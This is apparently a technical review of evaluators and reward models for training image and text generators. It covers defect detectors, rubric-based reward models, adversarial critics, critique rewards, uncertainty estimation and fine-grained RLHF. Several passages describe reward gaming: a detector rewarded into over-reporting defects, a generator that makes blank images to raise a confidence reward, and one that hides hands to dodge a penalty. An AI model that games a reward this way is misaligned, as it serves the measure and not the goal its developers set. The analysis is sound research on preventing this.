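A threshold of 0.5 is strict for small boxes. Two squares 100 pixels wide, one shifted 20 pixels across and 20 down, have an overlap of 0.47. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, since one square can shift sideways by four-fifths of its width and still match. Even at 0.1, more than half of the artifact boxes have no match, so the annotators disagreed about which defects were present or how to divide them up, as well as where to draw the edges. Misalignments may score higher partly because their boxes cover about ten times the area on average, which makes overlap easier.

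A single artifact box is therefore weak evidence for penalising the generator for everything inside it during training, because a second careful annotator would have drawn no matching box about 70% of the time. Random disagreement averages out over many images, but habits that annotators share do not. If most annotators check faces and hands first, the evaluator will learn to do the same.

Low agreement can also occur when two annotators each find real defects that the other missed. A developer can test this by showing annotators each other's boxes and asking whether they accept them. If they usually do, the boxes are reliable but incomplete, and an unmarked region may still contain defects. If they usually reject them, the guidelines need revising.

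People agree much more on scores. In two trials with 30 videos each, He and colleagues found that all annotators scored within one point of each other on a five-point scale for 80% to 97% of the videos, depending on the dimension. Liang and colleagues report about 85% for images. Scoring within one point is easier than drawing the same box, so these figures don't show that scores are more accurate, but they suggest measuring agreement separately for each part of the feedback. If annotators agree that an image has an artifact but not where it is, the developer can train on its presence and leave out the location.

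### Training a defect detector

Zhang and colleagues used this dataset to train a detector from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small vision-language model. The detector receives an image and its prompt, writes some reasoning, then lists the defects, each with a location, type, reason and importance score (the severity grade). If it finds none, it returns an empty list.

People supplied only the boxes, the types and short descriptions in Chinese. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, translated and expanded the descriptions, assigned the importance scores, and wrote the reasoning for the detector to imitate. It could see the human boxes while writing but was told to act as if it had found the defects independently. The reasoning is therefore an after-the-fact explanation, not a record of how anyone found the defect.

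The importance scores match human ratings fairly well. On 500 boxes, human raters chose the same severity level as Gemini, out of five, 64.8% of the time and were within one level 97.2% of the time. Each box had only one human rating, so the test didn't measure whether people agree with each other more than they agree with Gemini.

Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the detector learned to reproduce the reasoning and the list of defects. Zhang and colleagues randomly shifted the box coordinates by up to 1% of the image's width or height so that the model would not learn exact edges. The second stage used GRPO with eight answers per image. The reward weighted location at 0.6, similarity between the detector's descriptions and the reference descriptions at 0.25, and importance at 0.15. An answer in the wrong format received a reward of −1.

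The table compares the detector with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the re-annotators. A false alarm means reporting a type of defect that the original annotators did not find in the image.

| Evaluator | Artifact location (BoxF1 at 0.5) | Misalignment location (BoxF1 at 0.5) | Artifact false alarms | Misalignment false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.035 | 0.292 | 88% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.200 | 0.307 | 92% | 33% |
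| Detector after first stage | 0.255 | 0.376 | 30% | 20% |
| Detector after second stage | 0.263 | 0.387 | 44% | 27% |
| Re-annotators | 0.278 | 0.409 | 23% | 18% |

The detector locates defects better than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro and raises far fewer false alarms. The two general models received the output format but no training on the dataset, so the comparison mainly shows the value of about 29,000 labelled examples. It also shows the risk of just asking a general model to list defects, because both models found artifacts in nearly every image. Measuring only whether an image has any artifact would have hidden this problem. GPT-5.4 scored 0.736 and Gemini 0.733 on that measure, but about 59% of images in the dataset have an artifact, so a program that flagged every image would score 0.74 if the test set has the same mix.

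A detector can exceed the re-annotators' location score, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an upper bound. A version that skipped the written reasoning scored 0.288 for artifacts, above the human 0.278. It had learned from the original annotators' boxes, so it could pick up habits that the re-annotators, who had only the guidelines, did not share. On misalignments, it scored 0.352, below the 0.387 of the version with written reasoning. Writing out what the prompt asks for seems to help the model check the image against it.

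The second stage improved location slightly but raised false alarms for artifacts from 30% to 44%. The reward is a likely cause. Its location part gives 0.3 for correctly reporting nothing, −0.3 for reporting defects in a clean image and −0.8 for missing every defect in a faulty one. If an unsure detector's boxes would earn 0 on average in a faulty image, reporting a defect scores better than reporting nothing whenever the chance of a defect is above 43%. Since 75% of the images have at least one defect, the detector does better by reporting one when unsure. A developer who will penalise the generator for each reported defect may prefer the first-stage version, or a reward that penalises false alarms more heavily.

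A test on RichHF-18K shows why the share of faulty images matters when comparing evaluators. The detector, which had not trained on that collection, scored an F1 of 0.655 on misalignments and 0.812 on artifacts. ImageDoctor, which produces heatmaps and had trained on the collection, scored 0.952 on artifacts but at most 0.250 on misalignments. However, Liang and colleagues count an implausible region in 926 of the 995 test images and a misalignment in 851. At those rates, flagging every image would score 0.96 on artifacts and 0.92 on misalignments, better than either evaluator.

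### Writing the criteria before scoring

A fixed list can't cover every requirement a prompt may contain, so some newer evaluators write a rubric for each task before they score it. RubricRM, by Kan and colleagues, compares two images made from the same prompt. It chooses about four criteria, gives each a weight, and describes what each score from 0 to 4 means. It then scores both images on every criterion and picks the one with the higher weighted total. For a prompt describing a speaker partly hidden by a snail, with the speaker larger than the snail, the rubric gave a weight of 0.4 to having the right objects, 0.3 to the snail hiding part of the speaker, and 0.3 to their relative size.

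Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics and scores used to train RubricRM. It was told which image people had preferred, and Kan and colleagues discarded any example whose weighted total favoured the other one. RubricRM first learned to imitate complete examples. A GRPO stage then trained only its scoring. This stage kept each rubric fixed, because answers with different criteria would be hard to compare, and rewarded RubricRM for matching the reference scores on every criterion. The reward therefore penalises scoring errors even when the overall choice is right. For the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot", one answer preferred the right image but ranked the two images in the wrong order on how well they showed the theme, so it earned 0.63 out of 1.

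On MMRB2, a test with 1,000 pairs of generated images, the larger RubricRM model agreed with human preferences 72.0% of the time. The best earlier reward model in the comparison reached 69.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself reached 74.4%. To see whether the rubrics helped, Kan and colleagues trained the same models on the preferences alone. Across two model sizes and six tests of generation and editing, the rubric versions did better in eleven of twelve comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. But the rubric versions were also trained on thousands of words written by a much stronger model, and the others were not, so the structure of the rubric may not explain all of the improvement.

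A rubric can also vary if it is rewritten each time. Kan and colleagues generated five rubrics for each prompt and found that their criteria had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for prompts of different types. The weights of matching criteria differed by 0.10. They consider this difference in weights small, but a typical weight is only about 0.25 when there are four criteria, and a difference of 0.10 can change which image wins. If one image scores 4 and 2 on two criteria and another scores 2 and 4, the first wins with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but the second wins if the weights are swapped.

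The Thinking Reward Model from *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) judges one image at a time. For generated images it always uses three headings: match to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics. Under each heading it writes yes-or-no questions specific to the image, answers them, summarises the answers, and gives a single score. Experts reviewed the rubrics in its training data for gaps, overlaps, questions that asked two things, and questions that nobody could check. The same review would suit a fixed list of failure categories.

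Bai and colleagues then used about 4,000 pairs of outputs to teach the model finer distinctions. A reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula keeps rising as the gap between two scores widens, even after the better image is ahead. Training therefore pushed the scores of good images towards the top of the scale and those of weaker images towards the bottom. Their replacement gives a full reward once a score exceeds the other image's average by a set margin, with no extra reward for a wider gap. Agreement with people on MMRB2 rose from 65.8% to 67.9%. This figure leaves out ties and comes from scoring each image separately, so it can't be compared directly with RubricRM's 72.0%.

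The model also worked as a reward for training generators. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, three generators improved from 0.86 to 0.89, from 0.66 to 0.73, and from 0.66 to 0.72. In a comparison on image editing, the model did about as well as an evaluator eight times its size. In both cases the generator learned only from the final score, not from the answers to the individual questions.

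A rubric question such as "Does the snail hide part of the speaker?" is precise, but it applies to one prompt, so a developer cannot use it to count how often the generator makes that kind of mistake. Fixed categories make such counts possible. The Thinking Reward Model puts free-form questions under fixed headings, which allows both precise checks and counts if the evaluator records the heading for each failed question.

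### Searching for the most likely failure

Checking every criterion can be expensive. An eight-sentence biography contains around 30 separate facts, and a program can have endless possible test cases. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, note that an output which has to meet every criterion fails if it misses any one of them. If R(c) is 1 when the output meets criterion c and 0 when it does not, then

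overall success = the minimum of R(c) over all criteria c.

If an evaluator could always find the criterion an output does worst on, it would only have to check that one. RLAC trains a language model, the critic, to look for it. The critic reads an output and proposes something that is probably wrong, such as a date of birth or a particular input that will crash the code. A separate validator checks the proposal by consulting Wikipedia or running a test, and the generator gets the point only if the proposed failure isn't real. Both models keep training, so the critic has to find new weaknesses as the generator fixes old ones.

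Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with checking every fact. When the language model Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%, and full checking raised it to 86.7%. RLAC used about 77,000 checks, while full checking used about 439,000. On programming tasks, RLAC averaged 56.6 across several benchmarks, against 55.9 for training on a fixed set of test cases. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, while training on the fixed set ran 7.86 million.

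Two further experiments, on a smaller model, show that the method depends on the validator's answers and on a critic that keeps learning. When the validator's answers were random, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. When the critic stopped learning, the generator wrote less, and its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training. Training with a learning critic raised that number to 21.6. Writing less brought the share of correct facts to 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a learning critic.

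RLAC needs a validator, which limits where it applies. No simple program can confirm that a cat's paw is malformed, so an image developer would need a person, or another model that makes its own errors, to check each proposal. The critic can still be useful outside training, because failures that it finds and a person confirms are good candidates for new categories, especially if they would otherwise be labeled "other".

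### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

An evaluator can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, especially when it chooses between two answers and a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluators that write a critique before choosing. In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution, and the second contains historical errors. The evaluator correctly chooses the first, but its critique calls both answers factually correct and praises the first for its structure.

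They compared such critiques with human-written critiques of the same answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time. The rate was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained specifically as an evaluator. Rewarding only the verdict would reinforce these flawed critiques along with the sound ones. Developers who plan to train on the critiques can't accept that, though those who need only the verdict might.

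Their method, RM-NLHF, adds a reward for the critique. Another language model extracts the main points from the human critique and from the evaluator's critique, leaves out minor complaints, and measures the overlap as an F1 score. The reward is then:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the overlap is 0.5 or less
- 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 if the verdict is right and the overlap is above 0.5.

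Comparing critiques with human ones worked better than asking a model to judge them directly. On a small sample of 49 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini classified 42 critiques correctly by comparison and 24 by direct judgement.

Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, by training the evaluator with and without the critique reward. They report an average accuracy over seven tests of 0.648 with the reward and 0.616 without it. However, the seven scores behind the 0.648 figure average 0.634, while the averages for the other versions in the ablation match their scores, so the gain is probably about 1.9 percentage points, not 3.2. The critique reward improved the result on all seven tests.

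A better test of a critique is whether it helps somebody fix the output. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two answers to each task and an evaluator's critiques of them, and told it to write a new answer using only the changes the critiques called for. On a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the new answers were correct with critiques from RM-NLHF, compared with 82.3% with critiques from an evaluator trained on verdicts alone. On mathematics problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%.

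Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the critique reward for examples without one. This second model had to keep learning alongside the evaluator because its accuracy fell as the evaluator's style changed. Using the critique reward on some examples and the verdict alone on the rest did worse than ignoring critiques altogether, so a developer with only a few human critiques should not simply mix the two rewards.

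The way of measuring similarity also matters. Zhang and colleagues turn the detector's reasons and the reference reasons into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how closely the lists align. This part of the reward reaches its maximum at a similarity of 0.9, and the trained detector averages about 0.9 on the boxes it matches. GPT-5.4, which located artifacts very poorly, averages 0.87 on its matches. A measure with so little range is a weak test of whether a reason is right, and it could easily score two descriptions as near-identical when they differ only in the number of fingers. Comparing the main points one by one is stricter, although it marks down valid criticisms that the human annotator missed.

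## Estimating the evaluator's uncertainty and using it in training

An evaluator that misjudges some outputs is still useful if a developer can tell which of its judgements to trust, but most reward models don't indicate this. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman. A developer who had trained only one of them would have seen a single score, with no sign that it was unreliable.

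### Three sources of uncertainty

The evaluator may be uncertain because it lacks relevant data. For example, a reward model trained on photographs has little basis for scoring a woodcut. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it if the labels are for woodcuts.

Raters may also disagree, which is a form of aleatoric uncertainty. If 60 of 100 people prefer the first of two pictures, asking 10,000 more people will give a more precise estimate of the split but won't remove it. Clearer instructions sometimes remove it, because they change the question people are answering.

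Finally, the generator may be uncertain. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and on some prompts it spreads that probability over many continuations. Labels for the evaluator don't change this spread, because it is a property of the generator. A developer can also learn little from it about the evaluator's uncertainty, since the evaluator may be quite confident that an answer the generator was unsure of is right, or that one it was sure of is wrong.

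A prediction that 50% of people will prefer an output could come from either of the first two sources. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the standard way to separate them:

total variance = variance between the models' predictions + average variance within each model's prediction

Suppose three reward models each predict a 50% preference. Their predictions are identical, so the whole variance of 0.25 comes from rater disagreement. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90% instead, the average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but about 0.11 of it now comes from disagreement between the models, which more labels could remove.

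### How to estimate it

The most common method is to train an ensemble of several reward models from different random starting points. The developer scores each output with all of them and uses the mean as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. To save computation, the developer can build the reward models on one shared, frozen language model, so that they differ only in a small output network or in a small set of added weights called an adapter.

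The spread of an ensemble's scores can be a misleading measure of uncertainty, because preference data determine only the differences between scores. If one model scores two outputs 3 and 1 and another scores them 13 and 11, they predict the same preference, but their scores for the first output have a standard deviation of 5. *RewardUQ* addresses this by pulling every model's scores towards zero during training, and notes that developers often overlook this step.

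Dropout produces a similar spread of scores from a single model. The developer scores the same output several times, randomly switching off different internal values of the model each time, and measures how much the scores vary.

A Bayesian output layer needs only one pass. The language model turns each output into a list of numbers, z, and the final layer multiplies these by learned weights to get the score. The Bayesian version keeps a range of plausible weights, and the uncertainty is

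√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where the matrix H adds up how much the training pairs differed in each direction. Suppose H is 100 in one direction, where the training pairs differed often, and 1 in another, where they hardly differed. An output one unit along the first direction has an uncertainty of 0.1, and an output one unit along the second has an uncertainty of 1.

A reward model can also predict quantiles, such as the value that 90% of ratings for an output will fall below. To learn this quantile, the model is trained with a penalty of 0.9 per point when its prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high. The average penalty is lowest when ratings exceed the prediction only a tenth of the time. The distance between a low and a high quantile gives the uncertainty. This method needs ratings of single outputs, which are scarcer than preferences.

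Conformal prediction corrects any of these estimates using labelled examples held back from training. In the simplest version, the developer measures the evaluator's error on 99 such examples and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 0.8, the interval for a new output is its predicted score plus or minus 0.8, and it will contain the true rating at least 90% of the time. This requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. But the guarantee holds only on average, so the intervals can be too narrow for most woodcuts and too wide for most photographs. It also requires new outputs to resemble the held-back examples, which may stop being true as training changes the generator's outputs.

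### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* tests four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of adapters, dropout and a Bayesian output layer. The models learned from three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. Some started from general Qwen3 language models and others from Skywork reward models, which had already learned from about 26 million pairs. The reward model gives each output a score and an interval around it. A judgement between two outputs counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap.

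The Bayesian layer ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both of these methods keep the language model frozen, and both did much better when that model was already a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

The study also measures calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of 100 judgements and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. The average gap was below 10 points for every method. The error in the interval bounds was below one point. This is weaker evidence because the measure penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so an interval from 0% to 100% would have no error.

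The overall ranking also depends on a debatable choice. The score rewards confident correct judgements and penalises confident wrong ones:

correct and confident / (correct + 0.2 × wrong) − wrong and confident / (wrong + 0.2 × correct)

Suppose two reward models each judge 80 of 100 pairs correctly. The first is confident about 40 of its correct judgements and 4 of its wrong ones, and scores 0.37 on the metric in *RewardUQ*. The second is confident about everything and scores 0.40. A developer who wants to know when to ignore the evaluator would choose the first despite its lower score, because 91% of its confident judgements are right, compared with 80% for the second. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that its score involves such trade-offs.

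The study deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning. Many other settings affect the result of a training run, so it would be hard to tell whether a better generator came from better uncertainty estimates. Excluding training is a sensible way to study the estimates, but it leaves open whether a higher-ranked method produces a better generator.

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to lower the reward for outputs whose scores are uncertain. For example, if three reward models score one output 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and all three score another output 0.55, the first output's reward would be lowered more because its scores disagree.

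| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The first output has the higher mean score but ranks lower after the penalty. Even a penalty of a fifth of a standard deviation would reverse the ranking, so the developer's choice of penalty can affect the ranking more than the scores do. In GRPO, only differences in uncertainty within a group have this effect. If every output in the group loses the same amount, the group mean falls by that amount and the advantages stay the same.

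Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are versions of one formula:

adjusted reward = −β log(average of e^(−score/β))

A smaller β makes the rule more cautious. The adjusted reward approaches the lowest score as β shrinks and the mean as β grows. For scores that follow a bell curve, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean, which resembles a penalty developers already used.

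This shortcut can be far too cautious when the scores don't follow a bell curve. With β at 0.1, the full formula gives the first output 0.31, while the shortcut gives 0.17, which is lower than any of the three scores. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of variance. Hahami and colleagues estimate the typical error at about 71% of the true value with five members, and their formula gives 100% with three. Their paper is theoretical, so they explain what each rule assumes but don't test which one trains a better generator.

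### Shrinking the update

A developer can instead keep the reward unchanged and reduce the influence of outputs whose rewards are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, called UARM. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, although the reward model has little basis for judging it. The four answers in the group have a mean score of 9, so standard GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

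UARM trains the reward model to predict quantiles, corrects the intervals with a conformal step, and converts each interval's width into a noise variance. It subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, and treats what remains, S, as real differences in quality. Each output's advantage is then

S / (S + its noise variance) × (reward − group mean) / √S.

Suppose the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The rewards have a variance of about 44, which leaves S at about 18. The long answer's undeserved advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the good, concise answer is still unfairly penalized. Its advantage goes from −0.15 to about −0.22 because UARM still uses the ordinary group mean, which the long answer's reward raised.

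The conversion from width to noise also looks too cautious. On a bell curve, the full width of a 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations, but UARM divides it by 1.645. This doubles the estimated standard deviation of the noise and quadruples its variance. If the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the rewards, S drops almost to zero and the generator learns almost nothing from the group.

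Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three datasets. For each method, they took the half of the test outputs with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the method's predictions explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | No uncertainty estimate (random half) | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
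| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The estimates do identify more predictable outputs, although UARM's lead over the best alternative is small. According to the abstract, UARM also reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the paper reports no results from training a generator and lists such tests as future work. These tests matter because the predicted quantiles are trained to reflect how much ratings vary among familiar outputs, and nothing ensures that they widen on unfamiliar ones, which are the outputs UARM is supposed to catch.

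Banerjee and colleagues did train generators, and they multiplied the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model by the variance of the reward, so the generator moves less where the evaluator is unsure. They ran the standard and the adjusted method 80 times each on GPT-2, a small, old language model, with their ten reward models as the evaluator and a larger reward model as the reference. The share of runs that ended worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. The average result did not change significantly (0.31 and 0.34).

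The risk also fell in six further tests with two other generators, in one case from 36% to 7% and in another only from 48% to 41%. These six tests are less informative. A language model gave a range of scores for each output, training used a random score from the range, and the researchers defined the midpoint as the true score. The noise was therefore unbiased and its exact size was available to the method, which isn't the case with a real evaluator.

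### Asking a stronger judge or collecting more labels

Instead of using a penalty to make the generator avoid cases the evaluator is uncertain about, training can use a second evaluator to judge them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model and sends the cases it is uncertain about to a slower language model that reasons before it answers. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has a misleading style, a leading reward model of the time chose correctly in 46.6% of cases, which is worse than chance. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly in 78.9%.

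The reward model compares two outputs at a time, which avoids arbitrary offsets. It predicts the difference in quality and separately estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to the judge, which picks a winner or declares a tie. An output's advantage is its average difference from the others in its group. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, so sending them all to the judge would be slow.

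Xu and colleagues choose which pairs to send to a stronger judge by how far the pairs are from the training data, rather than by how close their scores are. People may simply be split on a pair with nearly equal scores, and a stronger judge can't settle that. With the same number of calls to the judge, routing by distance gave more accurate preferences than choosing pairs at random, and better generators after training.

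The same reasoning applies to active learning, which means choosing what people should label next. If a developer picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, much of the labeling budget may go to pairs where the choice is a matter of taste. Disagreement between the members of an ensemble is a better guide, because more labels can reduce it.

Uncertainty can also determine which kind of feedback to request. *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorted 30,000 prompts by the generator's uncertainty, measured by how much probability Vicuna-7B gave to its own answers. GPT-3.5 then wrote critiques for the most certain third, rewrote the answers for the middle third, and chose between two answers for the least certain third. After the generator was trained directly on the resulting pairs of better and worse answers, GPT-4 rated its answers 4.16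 on average, compared with 3.78 with preferences alone and 3.69 when the type of feedback was random. Matching feedback to uncertainty helped in this experiment, but Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 are very weak by current standards, and a better critic might make critiques useful on harder prompts too.

### Shared blind spots and too much caution

All of these methods can miss an error that every evaluator makes. In the penalty example, three reward models gave the second output 0.55, so the penalty left that score unchanged. All three may have mistaken a cat's reflection for a second cat, but because their standard deviation is zero, training treats the score as certain. Ensembles that share a frozen language model and a training set are especially prone to this, because their members differ only in the last step.

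Using different kinds of evaluators doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds, and its subtitle describes the first as "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places". *CalibratedRubric* (2026) measures the problem against human judgements. It keeps only criteria on which several language models usually agree, using the score

(1 + number of unanimous cases) / (2 + number of cases).

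A criterion with 18 unanimous cases out of 20 scores 0.86. On JudgmentBench, this filter raised agreement with human judgements from 0.604 to 0.743. Even so, the language models gave a positive verdict in 56% to 63% of cases, compared with 47% for people. A filter based on the models' agreement can't detect leniency that they share, so a developer needs some human labels on outputs that the evaluators agree about, as well as on the ones they dispute.

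Penalizing uncertainty too strongly discourages original work along with mistakes, because unusual outputs often lie far from the evaluator's training data. It also keeps the generator close to that data. The most extreme version is to take the lowest score in an ensemble, since one faulty member can then give any output a low score. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this rule did worse than the plain mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

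### Confidence in each named failure

Most of this research concerns one score for a whole output. Diagnostic feedback needs a separate confidence for each failure, because an evaluator may be sure about the extra cat and unsure about the paw. Evidence on calibrated confidence for individual failures is limited, and most of it comes from work on text.

The defect detector of Zhang and colleagues gives each defect it reports an importance score, which measures severity, not the chance that the defect is real. Its training data included scores only for defects that people had already marked, so it never learned to give a doubtful defect a low score. When the researchers turn its reports into rewards, an imaginary defect with importance 80 lowers the reward as much as a real one with the same score.

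For text, the group behind UARM has a more direct approach. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, ask an evaluator about each criterion in six differently worded prompts with the same meaning. If the verdict changes with the wording, it is uncertain. They then compare the amount of disagreement with about 2,000 labelled judgements, and use the result as the criterion's weight:

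weight = (1 + number of labelled cases with at least as large an error) / (1 + number of labelled cases)

The error of a labelled case is the gap between the average of its six verdicts and the correct answer, 0 or 1. For a new case, the majority verdict replaces the unknown correct answer. If the six verdicts split evenly, the gap is 0.5. If 300 of 2,000 labelled cases had an error at least that large, the criterion gets a weight of about 0.15. The researchers then scale the weights to add up to 1. They report more accurate preferences on five benchmarks and better results when they use the weighted scores in GRPO.

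When all six verdicts agree, the gap is 0, and every labelled case has an error at least that large, so the formula always gives a weight of 1, even if the evaluator's unanimous verdicts are often wrong. The method's mathematical guarantee limits how often a correct verdict gets a very low weight, but not how often a wrong verdict gets a high one.

These weights also combine the evaluator's confidence and the criterion's importance in one number. Formatting is easier to judge than tone, so it gains influence over the total whether or not users care about it. A generator trained on this total may become very good at following the format. Recording confidence and importance separately for each criterion would make this shift visible.

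An evaluator can also return no judgment. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for judging text against rubrics, checks each criterion separately and allows the verdict "cannot assess". The developer then has to decide how to score that verdict in training. If it counts as a pass, an image generator can avoid penalties for malformed hands by drawing hands in pockets. Counting it as a failure lowers the reward for a sensible pose. Leaving the criterion out of the total has much the same effect as a pass when the hands would have failed, so a frequent "cannot assess" is a reason to have a person look at the images.

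For image defects, a developer could run the detector several times on each picture and count how often roughly the same box appears. A defect that appears in seven of eight runs is more stable than one that appears in two. To turn the count into a probability, the developer would have to check a sample of boxes at each count against human judgement. The low agreement between annotators on where defects are would limit the precision of that probability.

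### Rewarding the generator's own confidence

*Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, by Kim and Cho, presents SOLACE, a method that uses the generator's own confidence as the reward and has no separate evaluator. The methods above, by contrast, reduce a reward's influence when the evaluator is unsure.

The generator makes 16 images for a prompt. SOLACE adds known random noise to each image at several strengths, and the generator predicts that noise. Smaller errors give higher rewards, which GRPO then compares across the 16 images as usual. The idea is that a model trained on many real images should predict the noise more accurately when the picture is realistic and fits the prompt.

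On the image generator SD3.5-M, SOLACE raised the GenEval score for including the requested objects from 0.65 to 0.71 and the score for rendering text correctly from 0.61 to 0.67. Four measures of human preference hardly changed, though one fell slightly. Training on a different reward, the human preference model PickScore, had lowered a generator's GenEval score to 0.54, and further training with SOLACE raised it to 0.77. The generator's PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73, losing about two-thirds of its gain over the untrained generator's 22.34.

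This kind of confidence can rise while the images get worse. When Kim and Cho trained on too many of the denoising steps, the generator began to produce blank or textureless images, from which noise is very easy to recover. They prevented this by training on only 60% of the steps. They also acknowledge that SOLACE can't target a particular goal by itself. A low reward means that the generator had trouble recovering the noise, which could be due to a third cat, a malformed paw or an unusual but correct picture.

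## Rewards for each category and each part of an output

The most direct way to train on a diagnosis is to have the evaluator give a separate numerical reward for each failure category, then apply each reward to the part of the output where that failure occurred. The generator still learns from numbers, so developers can keep most of their existing training code.

### Three kinds of error in a long answer

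*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this method, called Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A small language model, T5-large, answered ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question. Workers marked three categories of error in its answers, and a separate reward model learned to judge each category.

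| Error category | Text judged at a time | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | One sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | The whole answer | A score learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

They chose these lengths after checking how well workers agreed on where errors were. When two workers marked the same 300 answers, the workers rarely chose the same start and end points for an error, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence or part of a sentence contained one.

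Each reward applies at the last token of the text it judges:

reward at a token = sum of (weight × category reward) over all segments that end there − β log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the generator assigns to the token, and p₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The last term penalises drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

In the paper's example, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer starts with a false sentence, that water takes longer to boil there, followed by a true one about the lower boiling point. The false sentence gets 0.3 for being relevant and −0.5 for being false, a total of −0.2. The true one gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the whole answer gets another 0.3 for completeness.

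Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the older methods with a critic network. A token's advantage depends on the rewards at or after that token, with distant rewards counting for less. The −0.2 therefore affects the tokens of the first sentence but not those of the second.

### Changing only the location

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment on toxic language that isolates the effect of rewarding each sentence separately. The standard reward was 1 minus the toxicity score an automatic classifier gave the whole output. The fine-grained version rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. If the score starts at 0, rises to 0.1 after the first sentence and reaches 0.6 after the second, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.5. They add up to −0.6, while the standard reward is 0.4. The two totals always differ by the same constant, so both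 versions rank outputs identically, and the fine-grained version adds only how much each sentence changed the score.

GPT-2 generated four outputs per prompt. The toxicity of the most toxic one averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward for the whole output, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. Sentence-level rewards also kept the text more fluent, but they required a classifier call for every sentence. Outputs had at most 48 tokens, so locating the toxicity helped even in short texts.

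### What happened with all three categories

For long answers, Fine-Grained RLHF was compared with training that used a reward model based on overall preferences. The table's estimates of how much of the text is free of errors come from the same reward models that guided Fine-Grained RLHF.

| Training | Parts without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
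| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| One preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

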